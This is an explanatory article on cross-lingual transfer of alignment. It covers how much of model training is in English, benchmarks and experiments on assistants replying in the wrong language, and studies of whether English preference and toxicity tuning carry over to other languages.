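# How alignment trained mostly in English carries over to other languages

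## How assistants come to be trained mostly in English

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions, answer helpfully and turn down some requests, a stage researchers call alignment. Developers do most of this training with English examples and then offer the assistant to people who write in Spanish, Bengali or Swahili. They are relying on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language also changes the assistant's behaviour in languages absent from that training. Transfer does happen, but how well it works depends on the language and the behaviour.

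### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. A developer collects an enormous number of tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly from the web, and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but isn't reliably useful. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

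*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Training on example requests and good answers is now called instruction tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The model then answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Any training that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones is called preference tuning, and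 some newer methods do it without a reward model.

These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining text, but they had a large effect. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Safety training uses the same methods. Developers add harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate, and they rank answers that give dangerous help below answers that decline. They also have people attack the model, which is known as red-teaming, and train it on the failures they find.

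### How much of the training is English

English is already the most common language on the open web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes regular snapshots of the web that supply much of the text for pretraining. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot are in English.

Developers' own training mixtures have been much more heavily English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists 92.65% English for GPT-3 and 89.70% for Meta's Llama 2. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), another 8.38% of Llama 2's data fell into an "unknown" category, mainly program code, which left about 2% for all other languages combined. French had 0.16% and Chinese 0.13%.

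Developers rarely publish the language mix of their pretraining data, and *MEXA* (2024) treats Llama 2 as the exception. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the mix by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and running a language identifier over the output. For two sizes of Llama 2, where the true shares are public, the estimated and real rankings of languages agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. By this estimate, the widely used open models they examined were trained on a much higher share of English than Common Crawl contains, even those designed to be multilingual. A rank correlation is better evidence for the order of the languages than for the size of English's lead, so the finding that these models saw more English than Common Crawl contains is more reliable than any single percentage.

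Even a small share of a model's training data can be a lot of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), 8% of those tokens, or about 1.2 trillion, were multilingual. This helps explain how a model trained mostly in English can write good Portuguese.

Figures are even scarcer for post-training, the stages after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts only as "mostly English". Most of those prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, so the mix of languages presumably reflected what those customers used. Four years later, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) still described post-training as predominantly English-centric in *English is Not All You Need*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names eight supported languages (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese,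 Hindi, Spanish and Thai). The base model was trained on more languages, but Meta warns that it did not optimise or safety-tune Llama 3 for the others. Some developers have made post-training more multilingual. Cohere built its Aya Expanse models for 23 languages and gave them multilingual preference training and safety tuning, as *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) records.

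The imbalance, which began with a long head start for English, also reinforces itself. According to *Structural Silence* (2026), languages with more text online get better models, which attract the users and research money that lead to further development.

### Why English examples can change behaviour in Swahili

A model handles all its languages with one set of parameters, and keeping a separate copy of every concept for each language would waste capacity. Researchers can check whether languages share concepts by comparing activations, the numbers that pass through a network's layers as it processes a text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, review several such studies. Concepts are partly separable from the language of the output, and the middle layers of English-heavy models often align other languages with English. If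 safety training ties refusal to the shared concept of a request for help with a crime, the refusal should carry over to Swahili, but it will not if training ties refusal to English wording instead.

Ouyang and colleagues saw an early sign of transfer when InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its tuning data. Dhaliwal and colleagues have since tested transfer on a larger scale, with 220 tuning runs on translated maths problems and software commands. Tuning only in English was usually not the best choice. Adding even one other language improved results both in English and in languages left out of the tuning, and adding more languages generally helped further. The gains stayed small for low-resource languages whose structure differs a lot from that of the training languages.

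Takase and Honda report that two models solved fewer of the same school maths problems in Swahili than in English. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 95.6% in English and 74.4% in Swahili. Google's Gemma 3 27B solved 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili. A model that misunderstands a maths problem in Swahili may also miss what is wrong with a request in that language.

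Some harms also have no English counterpart to learn from. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) mentions "banana", which in South-East Asia is a slur for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. Shared representations across languages will not help if the concept never came up in safety training.

### Reply language, refusal and character

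Measuring how well alignment carries over to another language requires separate measurements of the language the assistant replies in, whether it refuses harmful requests, and its character, by which researchers mean the traits and manner it maintains across conversations. For example, if a Swahili speaker asks for help with a crime, one assistant might refuse in English, which is safe but perhaps unreadable to the user, while another might reply in fluent Swahili but help with the crime.

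Language confusion occurs when a model mistakenly replies, wholly or partly, in a language the user did not ask for. The term does not cover the natural mixing of languages that bilingual people do. Researchers usually measure refusal by the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but character is harder to measure.

Yoo and colleagues measured an "assistant axis" in the activations of Qwen3-32B, a direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters the model can play. In each of 31 languages, they averaged the model's activations while it answered questions as the default assistant and again while it played assigned roles. The axis is the difference between the two averages. They compared each language's axis with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was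 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Noise does not seem to account for the Swahili figure, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

Weaker ability in low-resource languages might account for some of the difference in activations. The model fully took on the assigned role in only 38% of replies in these languages, against 82% in high-resource ones. But the trend remained when the researchers stopped filtering for successful role-play. However, no human had checked the machine-translated prompts, and a difference in activations does not show that users would notice any difference.

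### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

A language's resource level is the amount of training data available in it, and studies use different cutoffs between levels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl. A language with more than 1% is high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource.

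*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) offers the main alternative. It sorts the world's languages into six classes, based on counts of Wikipedia pages and of the labelled datasets in two research catalogues. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages with virtually no data, 88% of the total, and class 5 contains seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Later studies often group the classes into three levels. *MLAIRE* (2026), for instance, treats classes 0 to 2 as low, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high.

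Arabic had 0.65% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, which makes it medium-resource by the thresholds of Deng and colleagues. But *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that it belongs to class 5 of the Joshi scheme, which makes it high-resource. Part of the mismatch may come from the automatic detector that Common Crawl uses to assign each page a main language. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a multilingual benchmark, the detector probably misses a good deal of Arabic because of its dialects and script.

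Resource levels also go out of date. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, while Yoo and colleagues, applying the same thresholds to the November 2024 crawl, classed it as medium-resource. Comparing "low-resource" results from two studies may therefore mean comparing different languages.

A language's share of the web is also a weak predictor of how much post-training developers do in it. *M-GATE* puts Arabic and Korean in its top tier, above Czech and Indonesian, which have more web pages. It does so because, it says, every leading laboratory does dedicated post-training in Arabic and Korean.

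### Too little text, or too little alignment

A language can be short of pretraining text, alignment examples, or both. Persian has plenty of text, including one corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. But Mortazavi and colleagues find that it lacks preference data (the ranked answers that preference tuning needs) and labelled data for many specialist uses. They argue that the remedy should depend on which kind of data is missing. This seems right, since collecting more web pages will not supply ranked answers.

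Deng and colleagues attribute safety failures to alignment. They say models learn their languages in pretraining, but later safety tuning fails to regulate how the models behave in those languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They list uneven pretraining and the lack of native-language preference data for alignment as separate causes, and add that what a model has learned about safety transfers poorly between languages.

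Correcting the shortage of other languages in pretraining takes a lot of computation. Takase and Honda compared models that had a large amount of Japanese in their original training with models that developers had adapted to Japanese afterwards. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text, and starting from a strong English-heavy model did not reduce the amount needed. Scores on maths and general knowledge in Japanese rose with total computation, whatever the language of the training text. Developers can also select training text more carefully, which need not weaken performance in English. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), models trained on carefully curated non-English text also did better on English tests, by 1.2% in relative terms.

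Alignment datasets are much smaller. *Multi-SFT* (2026) offers 502,818 pairs of instructions and responses in five European languages. In tests with nine models, tuning on this collection gave better results outside English than tuning on the English sources it replaced, with little loss of performance in English. The tests measured general ability, so they do not show that refusal would improve with as little loss.

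The two shortages are hard to tell apart from the outside because they tend to affect the same languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that either could have produced the differences they measured, but they could not decide between them without seeing the training data. If a model does well at schoolwork in a language but answers harmful requests there that it would refuse in English, a lack of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Such a gap is only weak evidence, because a plainly worded arithmetic problem is easier to understand than a veiled request.

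### What researchers study and what developers report

Safety research focuses on English about as heavily as the training does. Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety" and gathered nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. The papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. They dropped 28% as off topic and recorded by hand which languages the rest covered. They found six papers on English alone and one on anything else for 2020, compared with 118 and 35 for 2024.

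The gap has grown in absolute numbers, from 5 papers to 83, but the proportion of English-only papers has been steadier, at 78% of the five-year total and 77% of the papers from 2024.

Chinese comes second, with about a tenth as much attention as English. Most other languages appear only in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, which covers some 30 languages. Just over half of the English-only papers never name the language they study. The survey leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, but Yong and colleagues chose the venues likely to be most linguistically diverse, so a wider search might well have found a stronger tilt toward English.

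Test data are also mostly in English. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, cite an earlier catalogue of safety datasets in which 78.5% were exclusively in English. They also examined datasets that cover languages other than English. Of these, 89.7% include at least one language from Joshi's class 5, the languages with the most available data, and 7.7% include one from class 0, those with the least.

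Yong and colleagues also examined system reports, in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Among the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, 24 had such a report. Twenty of the 24 had wide multilingual support, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five. They may have done such work on other models without reporting it. An outsider who wants to know whether those models' refusals hold in Thai or Bengali has to test them.

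## Experiments on how English tuning changes the language of replies

Reply language is easier to test than refusal or character because a program can identify a language without judging the answer's quality. Controlled experiments show that English-only tuning can make models worse at replying in the user's language. A base model mostly continues in the language of its prompt, but some assistants built from such models would understand a question in Korean and answer it in English. This is default-language bias, a tendency to use one language, usually English, when the user's language calls for another.

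### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the problem. The Cohere team built the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Nine of the languages use the Latin script (English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) and six do not (Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean).

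The benchmark has two parts. In the monolingual part (2,600 prompts), the user writes in one language without specifying a language for the reply, so the model should reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual part (4,500 prompts), the user writes in English and asks for a reply in one of the other 14 languages, for instance by ending with "Reply in Turkish".

Most of the prompts came from public collections. The team also paid native speakers to write new ones in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean, and collected a set of long, complex English prompts. They removed questions that could be answered in one word, because software identifies the language of short texts poorly. They also removed questions about American presidents and brands, whose names could look like stray English in a Japanese reply.

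Confusion can affect a whole reply, as when a model answers an Arabic question in English, or only a few lines or a single word. To find lines in the wrong language, Marchisio and colleagues ran fastText, a language identifier, on every line of more than four words. No tool identified the language of single words reliably enough, so they used a cruder test for those. In the six languages that do not use the Latin script, they searched replies for English dictionary words. In languages that use the Latin script, they searched for characters from other scripts, which would miss an English word in a Spanish sentence.

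Let $R$ be the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the replies with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are then

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}.$$

The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the expected language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those passing replies that also contain no stray words. The word-level rate can mislead on its own. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one in clean Arabic, its line-level rate is 1%, but its word-level rate is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, $2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR} / (\text{LPR} + \text{WPR})$, which stays close to the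 lower number and is about 2% in this example.

These measures are strict, since one line in the wrong language fails the whole reply. But the team cut replies off at 100 tokens, so the scores do not cover language switches after that point.

### Assistants that answered in English

On the monolingual prompts, OpenAI's and Cohere's models had average line-level pass rates of about 99%. The instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B averaged 48.3% and 46.0%, mostly because they answered in English. Mistral Large averaged 69.9%.

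Llama 3 passed on 98.3% of Spanish prompts, 31.0% of German ones and 0% of Korean ones. A shortage of text does not explain this pattern, because German is a high-resource language.

Marchisio and colleagues then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, reporting results for six languages in particular: Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. Llama 2 70B fell from 98.5% before tuning to 6.0% after it, and Llama 3 70B fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. Cohere's models improved, with Command R rising from 85.9% to 99.6% and the larger Command R+ from 78.4% to 99.2%. Llama did worst in these six languages, but across all 15 languages Llama 2 still fell from 97.5% to 48.3%.

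So the Llama models could write these languages before tuning and mostly stopped afterwards. However, a base model with a high pass rate can still be a poor assistant. Command R's base version, for example, often translated a non-English prompt instead of answering it. The comparison also does not isolate the cause, because Meta's tuning differed from Cohere's in many ways besides language.

### Tuning one base model with different data

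For a more controlled test, the team tuned the base version of Command R in several ways. One version received only English instruction data, then English preference tuning. Another received instruction data that was 90% English and 10% multilingual, with most of the multilingual part machine-translated, then preference data that was half multilingual. The table gives average pass rates in per cent.

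| Version of Command R's base model | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| No tuning, one worked example in the prompt | 94.1 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
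| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

In the monolingual test, English instruction tuning lowered the line-level rate by 8.4 points, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. Making a tenth of the instruction data multilingual nearly eliminated the problem. When the team ran the benchmark repeatedly on the same model, line-level averages varied by less than a point, so random variation in the replies cannot explain a 20-point gap between the two instruction-tuned versions.

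The average damage is much smaller than Llama's, but the effect varies widely between languages. English instruction tuning cut the Arabic rate from 94.9% to 54.1% and the Turkish rate from 92.0% to 64.0%, while Italian rose from 74.0% to 96.0% and Chinese from 68.1% to 82.0%. Of the 14 languages other than English, eight got worse and six got better, so it is too simple to say as a general rule that English tuning causes English replies. Tuning of any kind makes a model less likely to produce a translation or other text instead of a reply, which may have outweighed the pull towards English in some languages.

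The harmonic mean of the line-level and word-level rates is also higher with multilingual instruction tuning. It is 86.0% for English tuning (from rates of 77.8% and 96.2%) and 96.9% for multilingual tuning (from 98.3% and 95.5%). Both figures are rough because they are calculated from averages, and the line-level average covers all 15 languages while the word-level average covers only the six in non-Latin scripts. Using only those six languages for both rates widens the gap, to 78.5% for English tuning and 97.1% for multilingual tuning.

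Preference tuning increased the number of stray words in both versions, even the multilingual one. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo, a family of open models. When given Korean questions containing some English words, the base model used characters from unrelated scripts, such as Cyrillic, in 0.24% of its replies. This rose to 1.88% after instruction tuning and 7.77% after preference tuning. A tuned model can therefore reply in the right main language more often and still mix in more stray words or characters.

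### How little data in the other language is enough

In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) ran an independent test on Poro 34B, a base model that had seen 129 billion tokens of Finnish in pretraining. They tuned versions of it on 4,692 English conversations plus varying amounts of the same material machine-translated into Finnish. They then gave each version 510 Finnish prompts and counted the replies that a language identifier classed as Finnish.

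When the model was tuned on English data alone, 47.45% of its replies were in Finnish. Adding a tenth of the Finnish data, about 400 conversations, raised the share to 90.00%, and adding all of it raised the share to 95.68%. Accuracy at carrying out the Finnish instructions barely changed, from 31.4% with no Finnish data to 32.7% with the first tenth. The model tuned only on English already understood the requests about as well as the one tuned with a tenth of the Finnish data, even though it answered more than half of them in the wrong language.

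Zosa and colleagues did not report how often the untuned model replied in Finnish, so their experiment does not show that English tuning lowered the share of Finnish replies. It does confirm that a few hundred examples can largely correct a low share. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reviews two earlier studies with similar findings. Between them, they found that tuning on two or three languages, or on as few as 40 non-English examples, can bring out much of an English-centred model's ability to work in other languages. The benefit for any one language depended largely on how much of it was in the pretraining data.

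In the Finnish experiment, English preference tuning followed instruction tuning in English and Finnish, and it lowered the share of Finnish replies only slightly, from 95.68% to 94.70%. In the Command R experiment, it followed instruction tuning in English alone and made the model worse at replying in the user's language. Perhaps a model that has already learned to match the user's language mostly continues to do so after further English training, but two experiments with different models and data are weak evidence for that.

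### When an English prompt asks for another language

The cross-lingual column of the table shows the opposite effect. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the untuned model complied 1.1% of the time. English instruction tuning raised the rate to 78.3%.

The untuned model could already write French and Arabic, but it did not reliably treat a prompt as a request, which English instruction tuning teaches a model to do. Without any training, one worked example in the prompt raised its rate of replying in the right language to 90.7%, and five examples raised it to 95.0%. The examples were in languages other than the one requested, so they showed the model the kind of task without revealing which language to use.

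English tuning can make a model better at following explicit instructions about which language to use, but worse at inferring that it should match the user's language. Every prompt and answer in English-only tuning data is in English, so the data fit two rules equally well, and a model could learn either to answer in the user's language or to answer in English. "Reply in French" leaves nothing to infer, and English tuning trains the model to follow explicit English instructions like this one.

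The results of tuning on multilingual data fit this explanation. The monolingual rate was 20 points higher than with English data, but the cross-lingual rate was nearly the same, at 78.2% against 78.3%. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that results on the cross-lingual test depend mainly on how well a model follows English instructions, since all the test's prompts are in English.

Users also don't state much of what developers want from alignment. For example, no user asks an assistant to refuse. The parallel is imperfect because English safety data contain refusals, whereas English-only data contain no Korean questions answered in Korean.

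Even good models were less reliable in the cross-lingual test. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 92.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% on monolingual prompts. Its cross-lingual pass rate was 97.4% on one set of simple prompts and 82.1% on the complex ones. Prompt length did not seem to explain the gap. Command R followed a language request about 86% of the time when it was a separate sentence, such as "Reply in French", but only 69% of the time when it was part of the task, such as "Write an essay in Korean".

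### Cross-Lingual Optimization

If English-only data don't make clear which language a model should reply in, a developer can add examples that do. In *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer answers in the language of the question. They machine-translated 6,400 English questions and their answers. For a Swahili question, they treated the Swahili answer as preferred and the English answer as rejected, and for the English question they did the reverse. The two answers have the same content, apart from translation errors, so they differ mainly in language.

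The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no reward model. Let $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ be the question and answer in the target language, and $x_{en}$ and $y_{en}$ the English originals. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under a fixed reference model. For any answer $y$ to the target-language question, the change that training has made is

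$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x_\ell) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_\ell),$$

and training tries to increase the difference $z_\ell = \beta\,(r(y_\ell) - r(y_{en}))$. The value of $z_\ell$ is high when training has made the Swahili answer more likely relative to the English one. The matching quantity for English questions, $z_{en}$, swaps the two answers. The full loss, which training tries to minimise, is

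$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(y_\ell \mid x_\ell)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(z_\ell) - \log\sigma(z_{en})],$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The first term is ordinary instruction tuning on the target language, which the method needs because a base model does not yet answer questions. Lee and colleagues left English out of this term because including it pulled the model back towards English and lowered its Swahili win rate by 8.5 points. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$, which scales the preference, to 0.1. They updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions in a text.

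Lee and colleagues tried the method on five base models, each adapted separately to Chinese, German, Korean, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-4o compared the replies with those from ordinary instruction tuning on the same English and translated data, and was told to take into account whether a reply was in the wrong language. The new method won more than half of the comparisons for every model and language. Some of the largest gains were in low-resource languages, which the researchers define by their share of Llama 2's pretraining data. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the win rate was 74.7% in Swahili and 68.9% in Yoruba. With Mistral 7B, however, it was between 50.5% and 51.3% in five of the six languages, which is within the margin of error for a tie.

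The method also needed less data. On Llama 2 7B in Swahili, it did about as well with 1,600 pairs as ordinary tuning did with 6,400. Restricting the updates to the attention layers worked in Chinese and Korean but not in Swahili, where the restricted version won only 29.7% of comparisons with a version that updated everything.

A win rate reflects both the language of a reply and its quality, and Lee and colleagues did not report line-level pass rates. They also tried adding an instruction to answer in the language of the question. If the method's advantage came mostly from choosing the right language, this instruction might have been expected to shrink it, but the win rate for Llama 2 7B in Swahili fell only from 65.0% to 64.1%. Either the models ignored the instruction or much of the gain came from better answers. The method is a plausible way to reduce default-language bias, but these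 results do not show how much of the bias it removes.

### Scores for later models

The original form of default-language bias faded quickly. Llama 3.1 70B, released a few months after Llama 3, scored 99.0% on the monolingual prompts. It scored 100% for Korean and Turkish, although neither is among the eight languages Meta lists as supported. If Meta's tuning data left them out, replying in the user's language must have transferred from other languages. Llama 3.1 scored lower when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, with 81.4% overall and only 51.5% for Korean.

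Cohere's report on a later model, *Command A* (2025), ranks Command A first on cross-lingual scores and an earlier Cohere model second. Cohere also created the benchmark, so it had a strong reason to train its models to avoid this failure. GPT-4o scores 88.9% in the report, 3.5 points below its 2024 figure, which suggests that gaps of a few points between publications mean little.

Now that whole replies are mostly in the right language, researchers have turned to stray characters. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave commercial models a translation test and counted replies with at least one character from the wrong script. GPT-5-Chat inserted Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of replies and Latin letters in 0.67%. The figures were 0.00% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.04% and 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B did worst of the five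 models in the main comparison, with 2.27% and 5.07%. A translation request names the language it wants, so this test doesn't measure whether a model replies in its user's language without being told to.

Newer scores can also look comparable to older ones when they are not. *TLPO* (2026) defines the word pass rate as the share of words in the right script, whereas Marchisio and colleagues counted whole replies. A 100-word reply with one stray word scores 99% under the new definition but fails under the old one. The definition of the line-level rate has changed less. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses the original one to test models whose prompts contain four worked examples in another language.

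### Prompts that mix languages

The benchmark leaves out prompts that mix languages, which bilingual people often write. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them.

For their own test, the researchers replaced some nouns in English questions with Korean ones, and did the reverse with Korean questions. Native speakers of each language judged which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept the prompts on which at least two agreed. The expected language was the one that supplied the sentence's grammar. The annotators rated a reply in the other language as more than a trivial nuisance for over 92% of the prompts.

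The models were strongly biased away from English. When the question was in English with some Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 replied in English only 20% to 25% of the time. When it was in Korean with English nouns, they replied in Korean essentially every time. The same thing happened with Chinese and Indonesian, and GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions with Chinese nouns. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the whole cause. A lack of ability cannot be the whole cause either, because the models almost always used the language the researchers wanted when told which one.

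The reply language seemed to depend on superficial features of the prompt. Models tended to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, and they replied in Korean more often when the prompt contained more Korean letters. Oh and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo and found that preference tuning had strengthened the tendency to reply in Korean. They suspect that prompts containing two languages mostly have non-English answers in the training data. In training models not to fall back on English, developers may have taught them to treat any sign of another language as a request for it, though nobody has tested that directly.

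Instructing the models to reply in the language that supplies the grammar helped some and hurt others. On the English questions with Korean nouns, it raised Gemini 3 Pro from 21.7% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5 from 75.2% to 26.0%. Training gave smaller but more dependable gains. Oh and colleagues tuned OLMo on 1,079 preference pairs in which the rejected answer was in the wrong language, much as in Cross-Lingual Optimization. The rate of correct English replies rose by eight or nine points on English questions with Korean nouns and by about 16 points on those with Chinese nouns, which the training had not included. But in another test that the training had not covered, where the instruction and the text it referred to were in different languages, one of the two combinations improved by six points and the other fell by four.

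## Experiments on whether preferences and harmlessness learned in English carry over

An assistant can reply in the right language and still give a worse or more harmful answer than it would in English. Developers shape the content of answers largely through preference tuning, so researchers have tested whether preferences learned from English examples carry over to other languages. The results range from strong transfer to almost none, depending on the behaviour, the language and the model.

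### Direct preference optimisation

Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Cross-Lingual Optimization adapts. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The symbols $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in that method, and the reference model is a copy from before training. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's current probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, divided by its probability before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss is

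$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\right].$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the model's estimate of the probability that $y_w$ is the better answer, and training pushes it towards 1. At the start the two copies are identical, so the difference is zero and the estimate is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference of the logarithms is then $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the estimate rises to two-thirds.

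The implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, scores an answer. The formula does not refer to language, so any transfer has to come through the parameters that all the model's languages share.

### Toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to tune six models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, each in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity.

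For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and for Cohere's Aya 23 8B from 56.8% to 23.2%. The weaker effect in the larger models may have little to do with their size, because Li and colleagues updated all of mGPT's parameters but, to save computation, under 2% of the larger models'.

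The tuning made continuations less fluent by an automatic measure and the larger models' output less varied. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed in the one model and four languages checked.

To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at mGPT's neurons. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. It responds by adding its own fixed vector to the stream, which makes some words more likely to come next. The researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the stream that marks toxic text. They picked the 100 neurons whose added vectors pointed most nearly in that direction, and 36 of these were active on English prompts that led to toxic text.

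Several of the 36 neurons promoted words on one theme, such as sex or political corruption, in many languages at once. Turning down these 36, out of 196,608 neurons, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's 0-to-1 scale. DPO on English data had also made them less active in all the languages. The intervention shows that these neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly through them, since training also changed the rest of the network.

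Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Of the 17 languages, these four have the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and mGPT's internal representations of them match English less well. The researchers measured this match by how often they could pair a sentence with its English translation using only the model's activations. Languages with a better match had larger drops in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. All 17 languages are high- or medium-resource, because the toxicity classifier does not support others, so the experiment does not cover the languages where transfer is most in doubt.

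### Preferences for better answers

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied general helpfulness. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference tuning. They trained one set of versions on preference data for 50,000 English prompts, and another on the same amount of data spread over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese.

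The team compared DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of answers, with RLOO, an online reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores new answers during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each version's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 instructions per language. The table gives averages, in per cent, for languages not in the preference data.

| Languages in preference data | Method | Wins | Losses |
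|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| English | RLOO | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9 | 35.5 |

A win rate of 46.3% is an improvement because the judge could declare a tie and the tuned model lost only 39.3% of the time. Preferences learned in English transferred to the other languages, but only weakly with DPO. The DPO version won 52.0% of comparisons in English and lost 33.5%, a margin of 18.5 points, but its margin in the other languages was 2 points. RLOO's margin was 9 points in English and 7 in the other languages. The English figures are based on only 200 instructions, so the comparison between the methods is rough.

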